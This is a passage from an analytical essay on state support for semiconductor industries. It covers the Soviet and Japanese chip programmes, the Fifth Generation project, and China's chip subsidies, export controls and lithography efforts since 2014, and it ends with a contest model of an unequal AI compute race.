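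Chip yields improve with practice, and Western firms got much more of it because they had civilian customers. Military uses accounted for only about 7% of Western chip production by value and 3% by number. American manufacturers said, either to the CIA's analysts or in public, that high volumes helped them find the steps that ruined the most chips. By the end of 1981, almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers made by Digital Equipment, an American company, were in use. Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982, most of them copies of the PDP-11. Some officials were also wary of spreading computers, which might weaken the state's control of information.

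Finally, export controls cut Soviet firms off from the best suppliers. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, eventually 17 countries, kept common lists of goods that none would sell to communist states without the others' agreement. The lists covered chips, computers, and the machines and materials for making them. Time reported that Washington had blocked the sale of one $13 million computer. Malashevich and Malashevich write that the Soviet industry therefore had to make everything itself, and that smugglers brought in only enough to study.

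The paper that Gates circulated reported that the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in about a decade. It was meant to get Western companies to guard their technology, which was a reason to emphasise Soviet successes. Even 2,500 machines are a poor substitute for normal trade when they are spread over a whole industry and their makers don't regularly service them.

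CoCom's export controls don't explain all of the Soviet Union's difficulties. In the 1970s it bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an older kind of computer memory. The company handed over the factory in Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build more. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4% of its capacity. The equipment was fine, but Soviet metals weren't good enough. Plated-wire memory was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese company stopped making it the same year it handed over the factory.

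Low production volume was probably the most damaging problem, because it made the others worse. Factories with few orders improved their processes slowly, so their chips stayed expensive and scarce, which limited the number of new customers. More money for laboratories would not have changed this.

The Soviet Union still remained a military superpower. The CIA thought it had enough computers for its most important military projects, and the experts at the 1986 conference agreed that it had built competitive weapons with dated technology. They doubted that this would last, since Western armies were starting to rely on much better electronics. A state can evidently stay five or ten years behind its rivals in computing for a long time without becoming weak, at least while their weapons make modest use of computers.

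### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 Japan formally opened its chip market to foreign companies. Rumours spread that IBM would soon launch a new kind of computer based on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which fits far more components on each chip. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes how politicians in the ruling party pushed for a joint laboratory. The computer companies disliked the idea, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) doubted that they would cooperate. The companies agreed to it because they wanted the subsidies.

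Japan's VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980 with five members: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. It spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million), including 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. The subsidy was smaller than the loans because the companies were supposed to repay them. If the companies would otherwise have borrowed at 8% and repaid after ten years, the subsidy was worth about 16 billion yen.

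About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked in the joint laboratory in a wing of NEC's research centre. The members had argued for half a year about where to put it. The laboratory concentrated on problems they all shared, such as drawing finer circuits, growing purer silicon and testing chips. Two other groups of laboratories, closer to the companies' own business, worked on applications. This division of work let rivals cooperate without sharing their products. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, 16% of which had inventors from different companies.

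Japan also had access to foreign tools. Sakakibara cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the budget, or $72–96 million, went on advanced American equipment. Researchers could study, use and improve the best machines in the world. About fifty other Japanese companies, including Canon, helped build experimental equipment. The foreign share of Japan's market for chipmaking machines fell from 70–80% at the start of the project to about 50% in 1980.

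The project's main technical bet was only partly right. Its planners invested in electron beams and X-rays because they expected that light could not draw circuits fine enough for the new chips. But the CIA's 1985 report noted that by 1984, contrary to many forecasts, American and Japanese companies had made prototypes of one-megabit memory chips with improved optical methods. Electron beams were still useful for making the master patterns that optical machines project. The work on silicon and testing was valuable whichever method chipmakers used, so the mistake about the most ambitious goal did not ruin the project.

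### How much did the subsidy contribute?

Japan's share of the market for DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. In a 2018 report, METI, the ministry that replaced MITI, presented the growth in Japan's share of the world market for all chips, from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, as a result of the project. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that the project and a parallel programme at the state telephone company later got credit for helping Japan catch up.

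Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, disagrees and calls MITI's role "wholly exaggerated". Japanese chipmakers often had close ties to a large bank, which helped them survive downturns. Their American competitors faced expensive credit and a strong dollar, had quality problems, and were slow to adopt new processes. In a later book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Irwin adds that cars and consumer electronics, Japan's greatest successes, received little government support, while a disproportionate share of aid went to slow-growing industries.

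The timing also weakens METI's case. Japan had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976, according to Fransman's *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (2009). But Fransman attributes part of that progress to earlier government policies, so the timing does not show that the state was unimportant.

METI itself calculates that subsidies to the five companies were at most 0.3–0.5% of their sales. That share is small partly because the companies sold everything from computers to heavy machinery. A better measure of the project's importance to the engineers is Sakakibara's finding that its annual spending was two or three times what the five could have spent on chip research by themselves. American companies were spending on a similar scale, however. Bell Laboratories alone reportedly committed $117 million to VLSI.

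The project probably sped up a rise that was already happening, and it didn't have to do much more to be worthwhile. According to METI, the government put in 29 billion yen, and sales of products that used the project's results exceeded 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. The government's money was 1.3% of those sales, so the project paid for itself if it raised profits by even a few per cent of them.

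Later attempts to repeat it were less successful. The National Academies describe another Japanese consortium that produced 246 patent applications from a group of projects in the 1990s but won little appreciation. One of those projects returned to X-ray lithography, which chipmakers never adopted for mass production.

### The American response

Japan's rise led to a trade dispute. In 1985 a slump in computer sales cut the market for memory chips by 60%. Of the American companies that made DRAM mainly for sale to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping (selling below a fair price) and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Irwin thinks the slump did more harm than the imports did. About three-quarters of the fall in American companies' revenue came from lower demand, and Japanese companies were losing money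 too.

In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop the dumping, and a secret letter mentioned foreign companies gaining slightly more than 20% of its chip market within five years. MITI had no direct way to set prices, so it pressed companies to make and export less. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Chip prices rose, and the Japanese companies reportedly made $1.2 billion from one generation of memory chips in 1988, which they could put into research. High prices also helped South Korean companies enter the market, while American computer makers had to pay more. Foreign companies reached 20.2% of the Japanese market in late 1992, but by then the computer makers had forced Washington to drop the rules on dumping.

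The government also helped fund Sematech, a research consortium that leading American chipmakers set up in 1987. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a hostile article, put the consortium's budget at about $240 million a year, including $100 million from the Defense Department. Sematech's 14 members accounted for 80% of American chip sales. They had planned to improve their manufacturing together, but were reluctant to share the processes that gave them an edge. In its second year Sematech began to work mainly with the companies that supplied the members' equipment, since better machines would help them all.

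The American industry recovered, but it's hard to give Sematech or the trade agreement much of the credit. Irwin attributes the recovery to companies moving out of memory and into microprocessors and custom chips. There is some indirect evidence that Sematech's members found cooperation useful. Ham and colleagues report that when chipmakers needed to prepare for larger silicon wafers in 1995, thirteen of them formed a new group under Sematech and paid for it themselves.

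### The Fifth Generation

In 1982, two years after the VLSI project ended, MITI began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. Its planners called these the fifth generation, counting machines based on valves, transistors, integrated circuits and VLSI as the first four. They hoped the computers would translate languages, hold conversations and give expert advice. Sakakibara notes that MITI modelled the programme's organisation on the VLSI project, but now wanted original research. The VLSI researchers had been trying to match IBM's next computer and knew roughly what it would be, but nobody had built a machine like the one the Fifth Generation researchers wanted.

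Kazuhiro Fuchi, the programme's director, bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers a question. Given that Kyoto is in Japan, that Japan is in Asia, and that a place lies within any region that contains its surroundings, the computer can work out that Kyoto is in Asia. The planners measured speed in logical inferences, the steps in this reasoning. They wanted 100 million to 1 billion a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines could perform, and designed computers with hundreds of processors searching at once.

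By 1992 the largest prototypes had roughly reached the lower end of that target, but they could not do what the planners had hoped. One reason is that searches grow very quickly with each step. If ten rules might apply at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step chains, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. People also had to write the rules by hand, and they could not write down enough of what an ordinary person knows about the world.

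The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary processors, which kept getting faster. If their speed doubled every 18 months, a special machine that started out five times as fast would lose its lead in about three and a half years. Few customers wanted to give up their existing software for a temporary advantage. The programme had cost more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million, and in 1992 MITI offered its software free to anyone. The programme had trained many researchers and advanced the study of parallel computing, but it did not create an industry.

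Japan's spending frightened other governments, and they responded before anyone knew whether the Japanese approach worked. In 1983 the American Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on AI and related hardware over the following decade. Britain also started a programme.

### Access to the rival, and the choice of method

Japan's success with memory chips depended on its relationship with the United States, the country it was trying to catch. Japanese companies bought American machines and sold their products to American customers, which gave their factories the volume that Soviet ones never had. *The Chrysanthemum Meets the Eagle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how they repeatedly imitated and improved American inventions such as calculators and digital watches through the 1960s and early 1970s. The United States was also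 Japan's military ally, and although it complained bitterly about Japanese chips, it mostly did not try to stop Japan from making them.

Bown writes in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* that American chipmakers led the 1980s dispute with Japan because they wanted protection and access to Japan's market. They entered the dispute with China reluctantly, and Washington came to rely mainly on export restrictions. Since 2022, China has therefore had trouble buying chipmaking tools, somewhat as the Soviet Union did, but its civilian electronics industry is more like Japan's. Japan is the closer precedent for Britain or Germany, because they can still buy tools and chips from allies.

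The Fifth Generation project failed because the state chose the wrong approach to AI, not because it lacked foreign tools or markets. People who believe in scaling think, with some justification, that they have largely removed this risk. Fuchi's team had a target for speed but no evidence that faster inference would steadily produce more useful answers. Today's developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly what a large training run will achieve before they pay for it.

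But a forecast of this kind applies only to the method that produced it. It can also be misleading. The 2020 scaling laws, for example, led developers to build oversized models. That mistake wasted some compute, but developers could correct it in the next training run. A state that pays for a factory or a specialised chip may be stuck with it for ten years. The risk is smaller if the hardware has many uses, as Japan's memory chips did. Nvidia designed the predecessors of today's AI chips for video games, and a government choosing AI hardware to subsidise in 2000 would probably have picked something else.

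## China's chip subsidies since 2014

China has subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014, and since October 2022 it has had to do without the best foreign chipmaking machines. Its results are therefore the best recent evidence on whether a state that can't simply buy AI chips can get them by building an industry.

### The Big Fund and local support

In 2014 the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, commonly called the Big Fund. It buys shares in companies that design or make chips, or that supply the machines and materials. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) gives the size of the fund's three rounds.

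| Round | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | 19.5 |
| 2019 | 204.1 | 28.7 |
| 2024 | 344.0 | 47.5 |
| Total | 686.8 | 95.7 |

The third round is slightly larger than the first two combined, and about the size of the incentives in America's CHIPS Act. The finance ministry holds the biggest stake, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms with ties to local governments. Other state companies have also started chip funds. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026) reports that China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a fund of 5 billion yuan in July 2026. In the same week, a leading Communist Party journal called for more "patient capital", meaning money that can wait many years for a return.

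The government also gives up tax. Under rules from 2020, a company that makes chips at 28 nanometres or smaller and has an operating period of more than 15 years can be exempt from corporate income tax for ten years. The usual rate is 25%, so a fab with an annual profit of 4 billion yuan saves 1 billion. A fab saves nothing while it is losing money, so the exemption does little for it in the early years.

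Much of the remaining support is local. The central government writes plans, and the provinces design and pay for most of the measures. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) found that around two-thirds or more of China's 31 provinces had acted on the chip sections of each recent five-year plan. Some cities, such as Shenzhen, also subsidise the use of computing power.

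Local officials sometimes back the wrong companies. The city of Wuhan backed Wuhan Hongxin, which planned to rival TSMC and Samsung and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers. Construction began in early 2018. The company closed in June 2021 without producing any chips for sale, after fraud and mismanagement had left it severely short of money. The Big Fund had scandals too. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the fund's head and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in 2024.

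A fund that backs risky companies should expect some of them to fail, so Wuhan Hongxin's failure alone doesn't show that the policy was a mistake. Bribery is more worrying, because it can send money to the wrong companies for years before anyone notices.

The $143 billion package that Reuters reported in December 2022 would have been about 50% larger than all three rounds of the Big Fund combined. According to Deng's *Tech war*, Wei Shaojun, an official of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said soon after the report that he had asked his contacts and nobody had mentioned such a plan. Wei was well placed to know, though he wasn't speaking for the government. He also called concentrating on filling gaps a strategic mistake, and expected Beijing to put more into fields where China was already strong, such as older chips.

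### Why estimates of the total differ

Researchers count government support in two main ways. In a 2019 report, the OECD estimated how much government grants, tax breaks and cheap finance were worth to 21 large chip companies. Goldberg and colleagues instead collected 58 government policies from 2010 to 2022 and counted the full sum each set aside.

Suppose a province buys 10 billion yuan of shares in a new fab. Private investors would want a return of 10% a year, but the fab earns only 4%. The OECD's method counts the 6-point shortfall as a subsidy of about 0.6 billion yuan a year, which is closer to the advantage the company gets. The other method counts the full 10 billion yuan when the province announces the investment, which is closer to the amount the province can't spend on anything else.

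Both methods can make a good investment look like a loss. A new fab often earns little for years, even if its shares later become very valuable. SMIC had a market value of about 957 billion yuan in November 2026, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). That is more than the Big Fund has raised in total, so some of the fund's early investments have probably made money.

China's chip subsidies are especially hard to measure. The OECD relied on published accounts, so it left out companies without them, such as Huawei's chip designer HiSilicon, and it tended to miss companies that had failed. Goldberg and colleagues found that China's national plans usually don't include a budget. They filled the gap with a Chinese market research firm's estimate of provincial spending from 2016 to 2022. They don't know how the firm made this estimate, or whether it counts some of the Big Fund's investments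 a second time.

China's figure depends heavily on this one estimate, which brings its support over the whole period to $42 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, compared with $51 in South Korea. China's GDP averaged $12 trillion, so the total is about $500 billion. The Big Fund accounts for only $47 billion of this, or $4 per $1,000. Goldberg and colleagues list the $47 billion under 2014, but it probably covers the fund's first two rounds, because it is very close to their combined total. South Korea's figure also depends heavily on one item, a $72 billion package from 2021.

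The provincial estimate works out to about $65 billion a year. If the provinces have kept up even half that pace since 2022, they and the third round of the Big Fund have together committed more than the $143 billion in the plan Reuters reported, even though no one adopted that plan.

Goldberg and colleagues also looked for subsidies in the prices that chip designers paid for finished wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. They estimated what a wafer should cost to make, given its design, local wages and the maker's experience, and treated any unexplained saving as a subsidy. On this measure, production in China between 2004 and 2019 cost 6.3% less than in Taiwan. The saving was 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea and 4.3% in the United States.

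Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is not unusual for a market of its size. Their method infers subsidies from the cost of making one more wafer, so it largely misses help with building a fab and would count unusually good local suppliers as a subsidy. In a race, the total amount of support matters more than its share of the economy, since a fab doesn't cost less in a small country. By their figures, China is far ahead in total support.

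### Learning from foreign chipmakers

Because fabs improve with practice, a temporary subsidy might produce a lasting advantage, and governments often justify chip subsidies this way. Goldberg and colleagues tested this with 17,089 survey responses on wafer orders from 2004 to 2019. Leaving out a small constant, they measured a producer's experience, H, as

H = Y + 0.18 × Y_other + 0.14 × Y_foreign

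where Y is everything the producer has made of one generation of chips, Y_other is its output of other generations, and Y_foreign is what producers in other countries have made of the same generation. Costs change in proportion to H^−0.36, so each doubling of experience cuts them by about 22%. The plausible range is 16% to 28%.

A producer learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, but there are far more foreign wafers. If the rest of the world has made 10 million wafers of some generation, a newcomer starts with experience worth 1.4 million of its own wafers. If foreign firms could keep all their knowledge from it, the newcomer would have to make those 1.4 million wafers itself to reach the same point.

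The main evidence for this is that later producers such as China entered the market at lower prices than the pioneers had charged. Goldberg and colleagues admit that China might have subsidised its early production, which could produce a similar pattern, but all the other latecomers in their data show it too. They also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China got less from its policies than Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did.

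Knowledge crosses borders when designers, toolmakers and chipmakers work together, and governments can interfere with that. The data end in 2019, before the broad export controls on China. Since then Chinese fabs have probably learned less from abroad, so each yuan of subsidy has had to pay for more trial and error at home.

### SMIC's advanced process

By 2025 SMIC was the world's second-largest company among those that only make chips for others. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 3.03 million wafers, 21% more than a year earlier, and used 97.3% of its capacity, 文 reports. Its revenue was $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from customers in China, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

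That is about $1,050 for each 8-inch-equivalent wafer, which is too low for most of SMIC's chips to be advanced. The AI boom still helps its older factories, because besides AI processors, a data centre needs many chips that manage power, control equipment or provide specialised memory. Demand for these older types of chip grew faster than SMIC had expected.

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is its third version of 7 nanometres. Shilov (2026) explains in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 fits about as many transistors into a given area as N6, which TSMC introduced in 2020, but that its chips are slower and less efficient than those from modern processes. SMIC used N+3 for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Lee (2026) cites the research company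 SemiAnalysis, which compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old Android flagship.

SMIC does this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print at 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. To draw lines finer than the machine can print in one exposure, SMIC splits the pattern into several exposures and aligns them precisely.

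Every extra exposure risks ruining the chip. If 20 layers each need one exposure, and 99% of chips survive each exposure, about 82% survive them all. If each layer needs four exposures, only about 45% do, and each working chip costs nearly twice as much, before counting the extra machine time. SMIC doesn't publish the yields of its advanced process, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to its actual yields.

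### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes either, but it clearly can't make enough. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei has also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

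DeepSeek, which has placed the largest known order, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. In 2025 Huawei gave the chip's speed as about 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly half that of the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. On paper, the new data centre would match about 80,000 H800s, 39 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. That is slightly less computing power than xAI installed in Memphis in 2024.

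Leading Chinese labs still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips, but they use more Chinese chips to run them for customers, which is an easier task. Their reliance on Nvidia for training may change, since DeepSeek's founder told investors in September that he aimed to train on Huawei chips, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

On 17 September 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 960DT training chip would launch in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960PR will follow in the third quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, adds that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei then plans a new chip every year until 2029.

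However, an earlier launch doesn't give SMIC more machines. Huawei and other designers can make a faster chip by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, but two pieces take up twice as much of a wafer as one. If a chip is twice as fast only because it contains two pieces, a fab with a fixed number of wafers produces no more compute than before. Improvements to the design itself can increase the compute from each wafer, and Huawei claims to have made some.

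Its other approach is to connect more chips. In September 2025, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that computing power was the key to AI, especially in China, and that Huawei would meet the demand with the manufacturing processes available there (CGTN, 2025). One of the systems he announced joins 8,192 Ascend chips. Huawei has since shipped more than 1,000 smaller groups of connected chips, though it won't say how many chips each contains, and says its largest design can support a million chips. Connecting more chips can make up for their slow speed, and China has enough electricity to do this, but it doesn't have enough chips.

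### CXMT and memory

American export controls have cut Chinese companies off from the newest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip to use memory the company designed itself, but Huawei has revealed little about how much of that memory can be made.

China's main maker of memory chips is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which began in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei. It too started with foreign knowledge, basing its early designs on technology from Qimonda, a German company that had gone bankrupt in 2009. CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM chips in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Its newest products are for devices such as phones.

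In the third quarter of 2026 CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times as much as a year earlier. It was also more than five times SMIC's. But memory has been scarce since 2025 and prices have risen sharply. If CXMT's prices had tripled over the year, for example, it would have sold only about 2.4 times as much memory. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's managers also mention better yields and fuller factories. CXMT is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to Japan's memory makers of the 1980s, with a large civilian market and steadily improving factories. It was lucky to expand just before a shortage, and its profits may fall quickly when the shortage ends.

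### Chinese lithography

SMIC and CXMT both depend on machines from ASML. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. By July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed Yuliangsheng's team and begun producing such machines, according to a source quoted in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Aishengna has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, two state shareholders and no website. The Information, which broke the story, put Aishengna's output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024.

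Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion lithography machines, and chipmakers are now testing them on 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). A source told Reuters that the machines were still far from matching ASML's. A fab needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers accurately without breaking down, and a few early deliveries don't show that Aishengna can build one. James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need.

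The news cast doubt on some forecasts. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast may still be right, because five machines in testing are not yet commercial scale. James's article gives an even later date, 2038, for the first Chinese machine good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

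EUV is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive project in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of them compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, as Gwern had done when he urged China to pay whatever it cost.

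### Export controls since 2022

The United States has kept tightening its export controls, with some important exceptions. The Netherlands and Japan began restricting exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI memory. In May 2026 American officials told exporters they needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The November rule on renting computing power abroad closed another way around the controls.

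Chinese companies bought what they could before each deadline. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, and a year later Reuters reported that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's AI memory. Chipmakers did the same with chipmaking machines. China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, and about 16% of its total sales in the first half of 2026. The fall is partly due to booming orders from elsewhere.

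Huawei's stocks of foreign chips make it harder to judge what the subsidies achieved. When the research company TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. At least some of Huawei's early output therefore relied on stockpiled parts and is weak evidence of what SMIC could make.

Washington also repeatedly loosened its limits on Nvidia's sales to China. After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and agreed the next month to take 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the much better H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

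Beijing itself has hesitated to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20. In September, they told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. They also held up the H200 at first, but then reportedly let a few large companies buy a first batch.

### A race for AI or ordinary protection?

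A government that cared mainly about its AI capabilities next year would have bought every H200 it could get. Suppose Chinese factories can supply 100 units of compute in a year and imports could add 200. Refusing the imports would give up two-thirds of the available compute. A government can justify this only if it expects to gain more later or doesn't trust the foreign supply to last.

Keeping Nvidia out of China would mostly raise the price of Huawei's Ascend chips, at least until SMIC can expand, because SMIC is using 97% of its capacity and Huawei has customers waiting. The usual argument for protecting a young industry is that a captive market lets local companies sell more and so learn faster, but this works poorly when their factories are already full. Higher prices would give Huawei and SMIC more money to invest, but that money would come from Chinese AI labs, which would have fewer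 chips in the meantime.

Protection may make more sense for software. Huawei has 5,270 developers who work with its AI chips each month, while Nvidia has millions of developers. Engineers who can easily get Nvidia chips have little reason to learn Huawei's tools. Beijing also had good reason to distrust Washington, which had banned and then allowed the same chip within three months.

China's five-year plan for electronics, published in September 2026, supports AI computing alongside broader industrial goals. It ranks breakthroughs across the whole chip supply chain first among its industrial priorities, mentions AI prominently, and supports clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. But its main target is 30 trillion yuan of electronics industry revenue by 2030, and it also covers batteries, solar cells and improvements to older chip processes, according to People's Daily Online's *China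 prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). One Chinese analyst described the goal as an industry that rivals can't easily cripple.

China's record looks more like insurance against a foreign blockade than an all-out race for AI. The EUV project and Huawei's giant clusters would fit either aim, but turning away good foreign chips while local ones are scarce is hard to reconcile with a race, unless China's leaders expect it to last at least ten years.

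### The 2022 forecasts after four years

In 2022, one sceptic gave China less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading fab by 2032 and less than a 5% chance by 2042. It is too early to score either forecast, and we may learn little even in 2032. If China has no leading fab by then, a forecaster who said 1% will score only slightly better than one who said 10%, because both forecasters expected that outcome.

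SMIC's progress so far does give some idea of where things are heading.

| Process | Leader's production | SMIC's production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nanometres | Intel, 2014 | Late 2019 | About 5 years |
| 7 nanometres | TSMC, 2018 | By July 2022 | About 4 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | TSMC, 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |

The gap has hardly changed. SMIC has advanced about as fast as the leaders under increasingly strict controls, which is more than many people expected in 2022. The table makes SMIC look closer to the leaders than it is, because it leaves out yields, cost and speed. To lead in 2032, SMIC would have to make about twelve years of the leaders' progress in six or seven.

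At an industry conference in March 2026, Lee Haiming of Chongqing Xinlian, a state-owned chipmaker, said that China was competitive in consumer chips but five to ten years behind in chips for cars and data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*.

The forecast for 2032 therefore looks sound, but the one for 2042 is more doubtful. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV reached the market in volume 18 years later. If China needs as long after its own prototype of 2025, its EUV chips will reach the market in volume in 2043, just after the deadline. If it needs half as long, because it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before, they will do so in 2034, leaving eight years to catch up with whatever the leaders are using. That would still be difficult, but a chance below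 5% now seems too low.

In 2022, Gwern feared that China's chip companies would collapse one after another. They did not, though his guess that their chips would be at least five years out of date was close. Geoffrey Miller predicted the same year that the controls would make China invest more. The third round of the Big Fund was 69% larger than the second, but the second had already been 47% larger than the first, so the controls may explain only part of the increase.

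The suggestion that China might aim at older chips has proved the most accurate. China exported $216 billion of chips in the first seven months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. High memory prices inflate that figure, and it includes exports from factories in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung. Still, public money has helped build a large and profitable industry in ordinary chips, while AI chips remain scarce enough for Huawei to raise its prices by 60%.

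## What economic models say about an unequal race

China's spending on chips does not show that a weaker side should spend at all, and the break-even calculation for the 2022 dispute left open how much a rival would spend in response. Economists have studied contests like this for decades, using models to work out what each side would do if both knew each other's costs and wanted the most for their money.

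### When effort buys a share of the chance

Economists usually start with a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Two sides pay for effort, which here means building AI compute, and neither gets its money back. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a side that supplies 30 of 100 units has a 30% chance of winning. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews versions in which the two sides are unequal.

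Let V be the value of winning compared with losing, and suppose it is the same for both sides. The weaker side makes x units of effort at a cost of c each, and the stronger side makes y units at a cost of 1 each. On average, the weaker side gains

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

In this model, two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The weaker side makes effort x at a cost of c per unit, where c is greater than 1, and the stronger side makes effort y at a cost of 1 per unit. Each side adds effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by what that unit costs. For the weaker side this happens when V × y / (x + y)² = c, and for the stronger side when V × x / (x + y)² = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y / x = c, so the stronger side makes c times as much effort. The weaker side's chance of winning is therefore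 1 / (1 + c). It spends cV / (1 + c)² and has an expected net gain of V / (1 + c)².

If c is 3.2, the ratio of the OECD's GDP to China's in 2022, the weaker side wins about 24% of the time, spends about 18% of V and still gains about 6% of V on average. The stronger side spends the same amount, because it buys 3.2 times as much effort at less than a third of the price, and gains about 58% of V on average.

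The GDP ratio is only an illustration. A larger economy has more money, but it does not necessarily pay less for each unit of compute. China's electricity is plentiful, but its most advanced chips are scarce and expensive to make, so nobody knows the true cost ratio.

In this contest, Gwern is right that a much weaker side should spend something, but wrong that it should pay whatever winning costs. To get an even chance of winning against a rival that keeps its effort fixed, it would have to spend 58% of V, and would lose 8% of V on average. If the rival then chose its best reply, the weaker side's chance would fall to 43% and its average loss would grow to 15% of V.

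The weaker side does better still if it commits openly to a small programme before its rival decides, ideally spending about 8% of V. The stronger side then needs less effort to stay comfortably ahead, so it cuts its spending from 18% to 13% of V. The weaker side wins only 16% of the time but gains 8% of V on average, slightly more than before. A government that announces a huge chip programme gives up this advantage.

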